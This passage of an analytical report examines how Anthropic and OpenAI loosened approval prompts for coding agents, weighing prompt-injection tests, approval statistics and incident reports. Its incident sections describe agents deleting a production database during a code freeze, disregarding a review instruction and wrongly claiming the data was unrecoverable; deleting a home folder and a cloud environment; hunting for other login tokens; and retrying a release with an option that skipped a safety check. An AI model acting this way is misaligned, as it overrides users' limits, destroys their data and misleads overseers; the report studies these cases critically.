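Anthropic also claimed that auto mode reduces the risk of prompt injection. It commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 attacks ten times each against Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic had not seen the attacks, which could have led an agent to steal data, commit financial fraud or trick the user into giving up a password.

None of the attacks worked against three recent Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) running in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with Full Access. These results appear to favor Anthropic's reviewer.

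But the recent Claude models were fooled in only 0.09% of attempts even in bypass mode, which has no reviewer. If this average covers the same three models, with 720 attempts each, that is about two successful attacks out of 2,160. The test is good evidence that these models were hard to fool with these attacks, but because auto mode had almost no successful attacks to stop, the test provides little evidence of how much protection it adds.

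The test may be more informative about Codex, where about 70% fewer attacks succeeded with Auto-review than with Full Access. However, Full Access also removes the sandbox, so we don't know how much of the difference was due to the reviewer.

The comparison between the companies has other limits. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks using an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, so none of the tested models had faced them before. It used its own connection to a web browser instead of the companies' browser extensions, so it did not test the extensions' built-in safeguards. The OpenAI model did worse on tasks that involved using a browser through screenshots, so the choice of tasks affected its overall score. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review after the test, which could change the results.

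Willison, who had long warned about prompt injection, accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent evidence before believing that Anthropic had solved prompt injection. For his own work, he preferred to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

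## What usage data show about approval in practice

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the permission prompts they saw in Claude Code. In August, it put the figure at 97%. It said a rate this high suggested many people were approving by reflex, though it also said most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

If most requests are safe, even careful reviewers will approve most of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 970, or 97%. Suppose instead that 200 are harmful and the reviewer notices and refuses only 30. The approval rate is still 97%, but the reviewer has approved 170 harmful requests. To tell these two reviewers apart, we would need to know how many requests were harmful, which Anthropic did not report.

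The true share of harmful requests may well be below 3%. In an OpenAI example discussed below, the automatic reviewer for Codex, which doesn't get tired, approved 99% of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users did. People also refuse harmless requests, for example because they want the agent to try a different approach. If many of the 3% of refusals are of this kind, the approval rate is even weaker evidence of how many dangerous commands users catch.

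The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands that anyone would object to. Allow rules should have pushed the rate down, because they remove prompts that users would have approved anyway. Anthropic did not say which users or months either figure covered.

Anthropic contrasted the 97% with how users respond to Claude Code's plans, which they reject 39% of the time. This shows that users don't accept everything Claude Code proposes. But even someone who read plans and commands with equal care would reject more plans, because a plan contains far more choices that a user might want to change than a command to run the tests does.

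The evidence for approval fatigue therefore comes from other sources. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, people who had already seen many prompts caught fewer dangerous commands. More evidence comes from the settings people use to avoid prompts and from what developers say about their own habits.

### Allow rules and bypass mode

By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

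The risk of an allow rule depends on how much it covers. Anthropic said that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% had almost equally broad rules, which allowed programs such as Python. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule had a very broad one, but if they cover only users with a rule, about 24% of active users had a very broad one.

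The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. It found that 14.5% allowed any Python command, 14.4% allowed any command for Node.js, which runs JavaScript, and 2.6% allowed the agent to open a shell and run anything. At most 31.5% of the files, then, contained any of these rules. This fits the lower reading of Anthropic's figures better, but UpGuard counted files instead of people and published its results five months before Anthropic's June figures.

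UpGuard also found that 22.2% of the files let the agent delete files without asking, while only 1.1% contained any deny rule. It concluded that many developers put convenience ahead of security. Some may not have chosen these settings deliberately, though, given the bug that made Claude Code suggest overly broad rules until early 2026. Developers normally leave these files out of published projects, so those who published them may have been less careful than most.

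Inexperience probably doesn't fully explain this habit, because OpenAI also found it among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues reported that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself in bypass mode.

The 25% figure for bypass mode counts sessions, so a fairly small number of heavy users could account for much of it. Anthropic did not say how many of these sessions ran in the isolated environments it recommends for this mode, so some of these users may have been following its advice.

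Anthropic also reported that 62% of users had used bypass mode or answered "don't ask again" to a prompt for a shell command. That figure includes people who once told Claude Code to stop asking before it ran a project's tests, which is a sensible use of the feature.

All these settings affect what the approval rate measures. Sessions in bypass mode and commands covered by an allow rule produce almost no prompts. The 97% approval rate covers only the requests that still reached a user, so the share of all actions that ran without anyone reading them must be higher than that rate alone suggests.

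### What developers say about their own reviewing

In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 107 software practitioners, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, which is fairly direct evidence of fatigue, although some may have relaxed because the agent had rarely caused problems.

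In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests. If they do this in practice, they could approve most requests overall and still carefully review the few that need it.

Wu and colleagues found only limited evidence that developers reserve their attention for riskier actions. Consistent with this, 21% of the developers they surveyed said they often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without looking closely at the request, compared with 36% for access to the internet or outside services. But developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

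Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more requests without checking them closely. Developers who inspected an agent's code changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems without scrutiny.

Both surveys relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, which may be too flattering. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests. Yet more than a fifth of the settings files UpGuard studied let the agent delete files without asking the user. The two groups were different people, so both findings can be true, but the gap is a reason to trust the settings more than the survey answers.

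Users may also approve a harmful command because the prompt leaves out information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user approval contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

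These reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often approval fails. They do suggest that even a well-rested user would miss some dangerous commands.

### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic studied how Claude Code users changed their habits as they gained experience. Its February 2026 report, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users more often let the agent run without approving each action. They also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user.)

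This suggests that people who stop approving every step still supervise the agent, letting it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. But part of the rise in interruptions may come from the change of mode, because users who have turned off the prompts can no longer stop a bad command by refusing it and have to interrupt instead.

Anthropic acknowledged that some people may just have been configuring the product to their preferences, since the default at the time required approval for each action. Users who disliked the agent may also have quit early, so that the experienced users who remained were a more trusting group.

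The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary posted on a forum of the investment association CFA UK. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thought better models were only part of the reason.

Stanford researchers have since examined similar behaviour in data that Anthropic did not select. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. Users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the final code the agent wrote. These rates are closer to Anthropic's figures for new users, even though people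 who install a special logging tool are probably not beginners.

The developers were much more active once the agent had finished a turn. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and did so about as often when it wrote nearly all the code. A model labelled these responses, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it suggests the developers were still paying attention.

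Together with the approval rates, this suggests that developers pay more attention to an agent's results than to its requests. That works well for a bad edit, which they can undo, but it doesn't help if the agent has already deleted a database or sent a password to another server.

### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrated how Auto-review reduces the number of questions with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI.

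| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the automatic reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied | 7 |
| Codex found a safer way after the denial | 4 |
| Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times, or about once every 14 actions. With Auto-review, it interrupted them three times, a 240-fold reduction, which OpenAI rounded to "roughly 200x".

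An agent that asked for approval before every action would have asked 10,000 times. The sandbox made 9,280 of those requests unnecessary, and the reviewer removed another 717.

The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. Assuming all seven denials were correct, the reviewer would have let through about one dangerous request if it caught 90% of them, as it did in OpenAI's test with artificial cases, or about 17 if it missed 70%, as Anthropic's reviewer did in the deliberately ambiguous tasks by Ji and colleagues.

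OpenAI called the snapshot illustrative and said the proportions would depend on the task and the sandbox settings. A developer whose work constantly needs the internet would send far more requests to the reviewer. OpenAI also reported that Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that its staff used in Codex's desktop app. Long unattended tasks use many tokens, so this doesn't mean most employees had chosen Auto-review.

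### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions comes closer to measuring harm. Of flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

To get these figures, Anthropic had a model grade each session on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, overwriting a temporary file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Anthropic counted harm of 7 or more as serious, and said that auto mode also did better at every other level it tested.

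The choice of sessions could explain some of the difference. Anthropic did not say what made its safety systems flag a session. If they flag any attempt to delete a live database and auto mode blocks the attempt, the session counts as one without harm, and the lower rate reflects harm that was prevented. But if they also flag sessions because the reviewer blocked something harmless, those safe sessions lower the auto mode group's rate without any harm being prevented.

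Auto mode was still optional in May and June 2026, so its users had chosen it, while the manual group included everyone who had never changed the default. Any beginners among them may have given vaguer instructions, which would make an agent more likely to do something they hadn't asked for. But people probably chose auto mode for longer tasks, which give an agent more chances to cause harm in a single session. That would make auto mode's lower rate more impressive. Anthropic did not adjust for the length or type of task.

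Some of the harmful actions in the manual group may never have come up for approval. Anthropic did not say whether it excluded commands that ran under an allow rule, and broad allow rules were common by then. Auto mode ignores the broadest ones, which may explain part of its advantage. If so, Anthropic could have gained that protection by ignoring the same rules in manual mode.

Using a model to grade the sessions adds another uncertainty. If the model made random mistakes equally often in both groups, the gap would probably look smaller than it was. But mistakes that depended on the mode could create a gap. For example, the model might rate a session as less harmful after seeing that auto mode had blocked something earlier. Anthropic did not report whether people checked the grades or how many sessions the model graded.

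In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans but left it optional for enterprise customers. This made a better comparison possible. Anthropic could have compared harm in a random sample of sessions from both groups before and after the change, which would have removed much of the bias from users choosing their own mode. Its announcement, updated in October, contains no such comparison.

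### More pull requests

Anthropic also claimed that auto mode helps people get more done. It said that among Team and Enterprise customers that had adopted auto mode, people who used it shipped about 25% more pull requests. It did not say how many people it counted, or whether it compared them with colleagues who used another mode or with their own earlier work.

If the comparison was with colleagues, the difference may arise because the heaviest users chose auto mode. Developers who run several agents at once have the most to gain from fewer prompts and probably submit more changes anyway. If they already submitted ten a week while their colleagues submitted eight, they would be 25% ahead even if auto mode had no effect.

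The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of useful work. An agent may split one change into three, and someone still has to review them. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59.4% of the code agents wrote ended up in what developers saved to their projects. The agent redid the rest, or the developer changed it or threw it away.

Anthropic published accounts from three customers on the day it announced the new default. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, wrote that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This largely describes what auto mode does. Users had fewer questions to answer, but the figure doesn't measure how much more they finished.

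At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included an action that auto mode had blocked. Anthropic presented this as evidence that the reviewer was effective, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. In Anthropic's March test, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, a session with 26 such actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one block.

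Anthropic chose these customers, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about users in general. Their habits are more informative, because even enthusiasts didn't use auto mode for everything. A Gusto engineer went back to checking each action by hand when Claude was working on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, used auto mode for all his coding but switched it off when Claude reviewed colleagues' work, so he could read each comment before it went out.

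## Incidents without effective approval, and restrictions put back

Agents have destroyed data when an approval step should have stopped them. In some cases, the user may have turned off permission prompts. In others, the user or the company had required approval, but the agent made the change without it.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent twelve days building an application with Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day, according to Tom's Hardware, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database. The agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

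Lemkin had told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. SFist (2025) reported that the agent later wrote that it had disregarded this instruction. The instruction was only text for the model to follow, so it was more like an Operator confirmation than a Claude Code permission prompt.

A permission prompt might have prevented the deletion, but only if it had shown which database the command would change. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working "in development" had deleted data from the production database, which held live data. Developers often reset their development databases, so Lemkin might have approved a command that didn't name the database.

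The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that he tried anyway and the restore worked. Yet the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a catalogue of incidents, describes the loss as permanent.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of why it deleted the database, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not the explanation is true. The agent had already been wrong about whether Lemkin could recover the data, which was much easier to check.

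In response, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones over the following weekend. Masad also said that Replit was working on a planning mode that would let users discuss changes without putting their code at risk, according to NDTV. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation.

Separating the databases protects live data even if the agent ignores its instructions, as long as the agent can access only the development copy. It also removes the need for an approval prompt before each change to that copy.

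### A deleted home folder

In December 2025, a Reddit user reported that Claude Code had deleted everything in the home folder of a Mac. The user had asked it to clean up the packages in an old project. *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a copy of the post, includes the command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first part, `rm -rf`, deletes folders and everything in them without a confirmation prompt. The next three items look like ordinary project folders. The last, `~/`, is shorthand for the user's home folder, which on a Mac contains the desktop, documents, saved passwords and application data.

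A permission prompt would have shown the whole command, including the dangerous last two characters. A careful reader who knew the shorthand would probably have refused it, but someone who had already approved fifty commands that afternoon might have noticed only the three project folders and approved it.

It isn't clear whether Claude Code showed an approval prompt. In *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, one commenter suspected that the user had turned on bypass mode and noted that the user had replied to comments without addressing this. Some commenters doubted that the deletion had happened. Claude produced the explanation of the command after reading the log. Willison (2025) quoted that explanation on his blog and treated the deletion as real.

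*Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions*, an article about the risks of bypass mode, describes a similar report from two months earlier, filed as a bug by the developer Mike Wolak. He was working on firmware, the software built into a device, when Claude Code ran `rm -rf` starting from the top-level folder, which contains every other folder on the system. The two reports make it more believable that an agent might delete far more than the project it is working on.

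According to the same article, Anthropic's engineers used bypass mode for a long unattended project, with a warning to run it in a container and not on "your actual machine". In a container that held only a copy of the project, either of these commands would have destroyed much less.

### Amazon's Kiro

Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about what caused a service interruption in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had let its coding agent Kiro make changes to a system used by customers. According to The Decoder, they said Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

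Amazon blamed the outage on "user error" and misconfigured access controls. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. GeekWire called the company's response unusually pointed.

Amazon did not deny that Kiro was involved, but it called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

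Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. In this case, it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, who had more access than expected because of a human error, so it could delete a live environment without the two approvals. Two engineers reviewing the deletion would probably have questioned it.

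Both explanations can be true. The access settings made the deletion possible, and Kiro chose to delete the environment. A person with the same access could also have deleted it, but might have been much less likely to.

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, as quoted in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*. To test this, we would need to know how many similar changes people and agents each made, and how many of each went wrong.

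### Accidents in Anthropic's internal log

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it described several incidents from a log it keeps of its agents' misbehaviour inside the company. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computer cluster. In another, an agent tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic said the agents had been trying to help but had gone further than the user intended.

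Anthropic also adapted several examples from the log to show what it had designed auto mode to block:

- An agent couldn't log in to a service it needed, so it searched the computer's settings and files for other login tokens. The user might have meant those tokens for another task.
- An agent wanted to share a script to get help with a bug, and prepared to upload it to GitHub's text-sharing service. The script might have been confidential.
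- A safety check stopped an agent from releasing software, so the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. This could have affected systems that other people used.

Some of these dangers would have been easier to spot in a permission prompt than others. The option to skip a safety check would appear in the command, though a user would have to notice it and know what it meant. In a search for login tokens, each command might look like a routine attempt to fix the problem, so the user would have to recognise what the commands had in common.

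Anthropic chose these cases and did not say which permission mode the agents were using or how much damage they did. It also described what auto mode was meant to block, not what it actually blocked.

When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the wrong virtual machines, the user had already approved a deletion. A second approval request would have helped only if it had named the machines about to be deleted and the user had noticed that they weren't the ones already approved.

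### How far we can generalise from these cases

These cases show how agents can cause serious damage, and each points to a different remedy. Replit needed to separate its databases, while Amazon needed to stop an agent from using its operator's access to get around the approval rule. A container would have reduced the damage to the Mac, even if nobody had read the prompt.

We can't tell from these reports how often such accidents happen. People are more likely to post about losing a whole home folder than about losing an hour's work, which they may just redo. Companies also have reasons to keep accidents private. Even a complete list of accidents wouldn't give us a rate unless we knew how many tasks agents had completed without one.

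The reports also don't show that relaxing restrictions made accidents more common. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. Accidents in those sessions would suggest that bypass mode was more dangerous only if they made up much more than a quarter of all accidents, and even then, people may have been using it for longer or riskier tasks.

The public cases provide even less evidence about automatic reviewers, because the Replit, Mac, Wolak and Kiro accidents all happened in 2025, before Anthropic released auto mode and OpenAI released Auto-review. These reviewers might have prevented some of the accidents, or they might have missed the same dangers.

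In 2026, agents also broke into computer systems during developers' tests. Those incidents raise serious questions about how companies test agents, but they did not result from a user relaxing a permission setting, so they are poor evidence for or against the changes to permission prompts.

### Narrower restrictions on dangerous actions

Anthropic responded to the risk of accidents by adding checks for particular kinds of damage rather than bringing back a prompt for every command.

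In January 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles conflicts between a user's rules. Before the change, if a developer allowed all shell commands but asked Claude Code to check before using `rm`, the command for deleting files, the broader rule took precedence and Claude Code deleted files without asking. After the change, Claude Code asked the developer first.

In June 2026, Anthropic changed the mode that automatically accepts edits so that it prompts the user before writing files that can run code, according to its *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026). Instructions added to such a file might not run until days later, when a developer opens the project.

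That month, Anthropic also made auto mode stricter. Its reviewer now blocks several commands that discard work unless the user asked to lose the changes. It also blocks commands that tear down cloud systems unless the user asked to remove that particular system, so a request such as "clean up the test setup" might no longer be enough. This rule addresses the kind of damage Kiro reportedly caused, but Anthropic did not say that any particular incident prompted it.

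Anthropic's current documentation describes another safeguard for unsaved work. Before running a command that could discard such work, Claude Code checks whether the project contains any and tells the reviewer, who can then distinguish a command that would erase work from the same command in a project with none to lose.

In Anthropic's auto mode, Claude Code also still asks the user by default, instead of leaving the decision to the reviewer, if it recognises that an `rm` command would delete the home folder or another critical folder. The command from the Mac report would now trigger this prompt. It would also do so in bypass mode, unless the user had turned the prompt off.

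The check covers some commands whose danger is hard for a person to see. For example, `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` deletes everything in the folder stored in the variable `DIR`. If a mistake elsewhere has left `DIR` empty, the command becomes `rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete everything on the system. Claude Code flags the original command and suggests a version that stops with an error if `DIR` is empty.

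But the check can miss dangerous deletions, and it doesn't cover every program that can delete files. Anthropic advises users not to treat it as a replacement for a sandbox.

A prompt can also leave an agent waiting overnight if nobody is there to answer it. In auto mode and bypass mode, the prompt for a critical deletion in the terminal now expires after two minutes. Claude Code then blocks the command and tells the agent what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it blocks further critical deletions immediately until the user sends a new message.

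In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks and later resumed it with monitoring. The pause applied to OpenAI's own staff, so it did not bring back prompts that the company had removed for customers.

### Bypass mode became stricter and looser

Anthropic has repeatedly changed which actions still need approval in bypass mode.

| Date in 2026 | Change in bypass mode | Effect |
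|---|---|---|
| About March | Claude Code asks before changing protected folders such as `.git` | Stricter |
| About the end of April | It stops asking about those folders | Looser |
| 22 October | The desktop app and VS Code refuse dangerous deletions instead of asking | Stricter |
| By November | Users can turn off the prompt for dangerous deletions | Looser |
| 6 November | A user's rule to ask before every shell command also covers a tool that watches network connections | Stricter |
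| 9 November | Add-ons written by Claude turn on without asking | Looser |
| About 17 November | Claude Code asks about some other actions, or refuses them | Stricter |

Anthropic added the restriction on protected folders and then removed it. The `.git` folder holds a project's history and can contain small programs that run automatically when a developer saves a change to that history.

According to the software company TrueFoundry, Claude Code began showing a prompt in version 2.1.78 before it changed most files in these folders, even in bypass mode. The blog RoboRhythms said this had broken bypass mode. An unexpected prompt can delay an unattended task for hours. In version 2.1.126, Anthropic removed the prompts for these folders and for files that run commands when a terminal opens, but kept the prompt for catastrophic deletions.

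Anthropic narrowed another check soon after adding it. On 3 November, according to Anthropic's changelog, Claude Code began asking before a web request or shell command sent the user's account email address over the network. Six days later, Anthropic limited the check to a small group of shell commands and made Claude Code refuse those without asking. It said other commands and scheduled tasks would no longer stop at the prompt.

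The latest change appears in the notes for version 2.1.326, which Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) first recorded on 17 November. It requires approval for "some tool calls" in bypass mode, and Claude Code refuses them if nobody is there to ask. It also requires approval in that mode for some additional commands in PowerShell, the command language often used on Windows.

Anthropic's official changelog up to 10 November doesn't include this release, so the evidence for the change is Releasebot's copy of the release notes. The notes don't identify the affected actions or give a reason for the change. We can't tell whether it followed an accident, a security report or an internal test, or how many users will notice it.

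In the same release, Anthropic fixed two problems with what Claude Code shows users. Claude Code had sometimes summarised commands that deleted or overwrote files as a search or a read, which could have misled someone watching the agent work. It had also shown a misleading warning about dangerous deletions on some commands that didn't use `rm`, and people who see false warnings can learn to ignore real ones.

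Anthropic also fixed a problem at the end of setup, where pressing Enter one extra time could accept an offer to make auto mode the default. Some users may therefore have let a model review their agent's actions without meaning to.

But the release loosened another restriction. According to the notes, sessions at organisations with Anthropic's health privacy configuration now start in auto mode by default, instead of Manual mode as before. Anthropic's documentation still described the Manual default on 24 November, so it isn't clear whether the change had reached all of these organisations.

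## Who decided each change, and what evidence they published

OpenAI and Anthropic decided on the main changes themselves and, as far as their documents show, needed nobody else's approval. They also chose what evidence to publish and when.

| Change | Who decided | Evidence published before or with it | Later evidence | Stated condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode in Claude Code, by about May 2025 | Anthropic offers it, users turn it on | Unclear; the changelog has no launch entry | Usage figures from 2026 | Unclear |
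| Operator's merger into ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI; individuals not documented | System card with test scores | Test scores for later models | Not documented |
| Configurable confirmations, March 2026 | OpenAI; individuals not documented | Confirmation scores in the system card | Test with and without OpenAI's policy, September 2026 | Not documented |
| Auto mode as an option, March 2026 | Anthropic; individuals not documented | The reviewer's miss rates, one day after release | Study of 1,053 testers, August 2026 | Not documented |
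| Auto-review in Codex, April 2026 | OpenAI; individuals not documented | Not documented | Test results one week after release | Not documented |
| Auto mode as the default in Claude Code, August 2026 | Anthropic; individuals not documented | Tester study, outside tests and session data, one week before the switch | A researcher reported a way past the reviewer | Not documented |
| Auto mode as the default in most Claude apps, October 2026 | Anthropic; individuals not documented | Data for Claude Code only | Not documented | Not documented |

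We know who wrote some of the announcements, but not who made the decisions. Anthropic credited its August article to Conner Phillippi, a member of its technical staff, and listed seven contributors. Trębacz and colleagues reported OpenAI's results for Auto-review. Neither document states who could have stopped the change or whether anyone inside the company argued against it.

Trębacz and colleagues came closest to describing how a company reached its decision. They wanted tests of both safety and usability before OpenAI staff used Auto-review. They concluded that Auto-review was conservative enough for the company's security teams and didn't get in researchers' way. They did not say what scores would have led them to reject it.

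Anthropic published its data on 7 August and began changing the default on 14 August. Outsiders had a week, which was enough time to criticise the tester study but not to repeat it. In July, Anthropic's Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar had told Willison that almost everyone at the company already used auto mode, and Wu had said that evaluations would follow in the coming weeks.

Trying a feature on staff first is sensible, but staff may have protections that customers lack. OpenAI requires its employees to keep Codex in the sandbox, and its security team can check afterwards what happened. If a computer raises an alert about Codex, an AI system reads the logs to determine what the employee asked for and which actions went ahead, then sends its analysis to the team. A freelance programmer using the same reviewer has no security team to notice a mistake.

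Neither company said what result would make it bring back an earlier restriction. OpenAI said only that it could update its confirmation policy quickly if it found problems. Anthropic could have promised, for example, to return new users to manual approval if the rate of serious unrequested harm in a random sample of sessions rose above a certain level.

Both companies can reverse a change quickly. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the company can switch off auto mode from its own servers, and new sessions then start in Manual mode. Anthropic returned some non-interactive runs to Manual mode in October but gave no reason, so we can't use that case to predict when it would do so again.

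### The evidence for the other Claude apps

Anthropic announced the October extension in a note at the top of its August article, where it also stated that the article's data are specifically for Claude Code. Anthropic's *Release notes* for its apps, which run to 12 November, have no entry for the new default.

Some Claude apps can do things that the published tests of Claude Code did not cover. Since July, Claude has been able to send email, change calendar events and edit files through Microsoft 365, if an administrator allows it. In September, Anthropic began letting Pro and Max users hand over larger tasks from any conversation. It isn't clear which of these features the new default covers, because Anthropic did not list the apps that would get auto mode.

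Ji and colleagues found that auto mode did much worse when the user's request was ambiguous. For example, a manager might ask Claude to send the salary spreadsheet to Chris when the company has two employees called Chris. Sending a spreadsheet to a colleague is an ordinary action, so a reviewer would have to work out which Chris the manager meant. In Anthropic's tester study, by contrast, the commands were clearly dangerous.

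People might do better here too. A manager who would miss a dangerous shell command could easily notice the wrong surname in a draft email. Auto mode's advantage over people could therefore be smaller in these apps than in Claude Code, or disappear. Anthropic has not published miss rates for the reviewer or users in its other apps.

### How the choice is divided

OpenAI and Anthropic choose the default and decide which other modes exist. Administrators, developers and users choose within those limits.

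The default matters most for people who never change their settings. Claude Code shows them a notice with a link to the documentation the first time it starts a session in auto mode. In a terminal, the notice appears once. Users can switch back to Manual mode at any time, but they need to know that there may be a reason to.

Administrators can choose another default mode, block a mode, or add actions that the reviewer must never approve, even if an employee asks for them. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, used these settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

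Anthropic has also changed what happens if an administrator does nothing. When auto mode launched on Team plans in March, an administrator had to approve it before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). By November, it was available on Team and Enterprise plans unless an administrator turned it off.

Developers who build on OpenAI's models can write their own confirmation policies, but OpenAI did not let end users adjust them at launch. So a travel company might have more say than its customer over whether a booking agent asks before giving the customer's passport number to an airline.

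Users decide whether to turn on bypass mode, unless an administrator has blocked it. Anthropic calls the mode "unsafe in most situations" but continues to offer it. Claude Code ignores project settings that select auto mode or bypass mode, so downloading someone else's project can't turn off a user's permission prompts.

Users can also weaken the reviewer without leaving auto mode, because recent versions of Claude Code let them choose which model does the reviewing. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both spotting risks and understanding what the user wanted. A user who picks a weaker model to save money may therefore get a worse reviewer, while the screen still shows that auto mode is on.

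This division can make it hard to say who is responsible for an accident. For example, an agent in auto mode might delete a customer database after a vague request to tidy up. Anthropic chose the default, the administrator left it in place, and the user wrote the request. Each could reasonably say that someone else had the chance to prevent the deletion.

### Whether a safety framework or the law required a review

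When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it applied its Preparedness Framework, a written commitment to track model capabilities that could cause severe harm and to add safeguards against them. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards for that level. It covered confirmations, watch mode and the refusal of bank transfers in a separate part of the system card, on risks specific to the product.

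OpenAI kept the same separation when it made confirmations configurable in GPT-5.4, its first general-purpose model with safeguards for high capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI described those safeguards under the framework, but reported the confirmation tests elsewhere in the card, with its ordinary safety tests.

OpenAI therefore reviewed both models under the framework, but apparently did not have to review its rules on when an agent should ask the user. The framework covers harms on the scale of a biological weapon. An agent that sends $900 to the wrong landlord can do real damage to one person, but that damage is far below the framework's threshold. Trębacz and colleagues did not mention the framework in their account of Auto-review.

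Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, also focuses on catastrophic risks. Anthropic did not mention a review under the policy when it introduced auto mode or when it made it the default, though it may have done one privately. The policy probably didn't require one, because a new reviewer for shell commands does not make the underlying model more capable of causing a catastrophe.

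Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but the EU had postponed the requirement and it did not yet apply in November 2026. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its purpose, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. A general coding agent would not normally qualify, although a company that used one to rank applicants might come under the rules.

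Article 14 also doesn't require a developer to submit each new default for approval. It requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively and helps them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If those rules did apply to an agent, a permission prompt that most people approve without reading might not satisfy them.

None of these three sets of rules appears to have made the companies review the changes or publish evidence for them. Anthropic's tester study and OpenAI's Auto-review results seem to have been voluntary, and so was the decision to publish nothing comparable for the other Claude apps.

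### Provisional limits, eased as evidence came in

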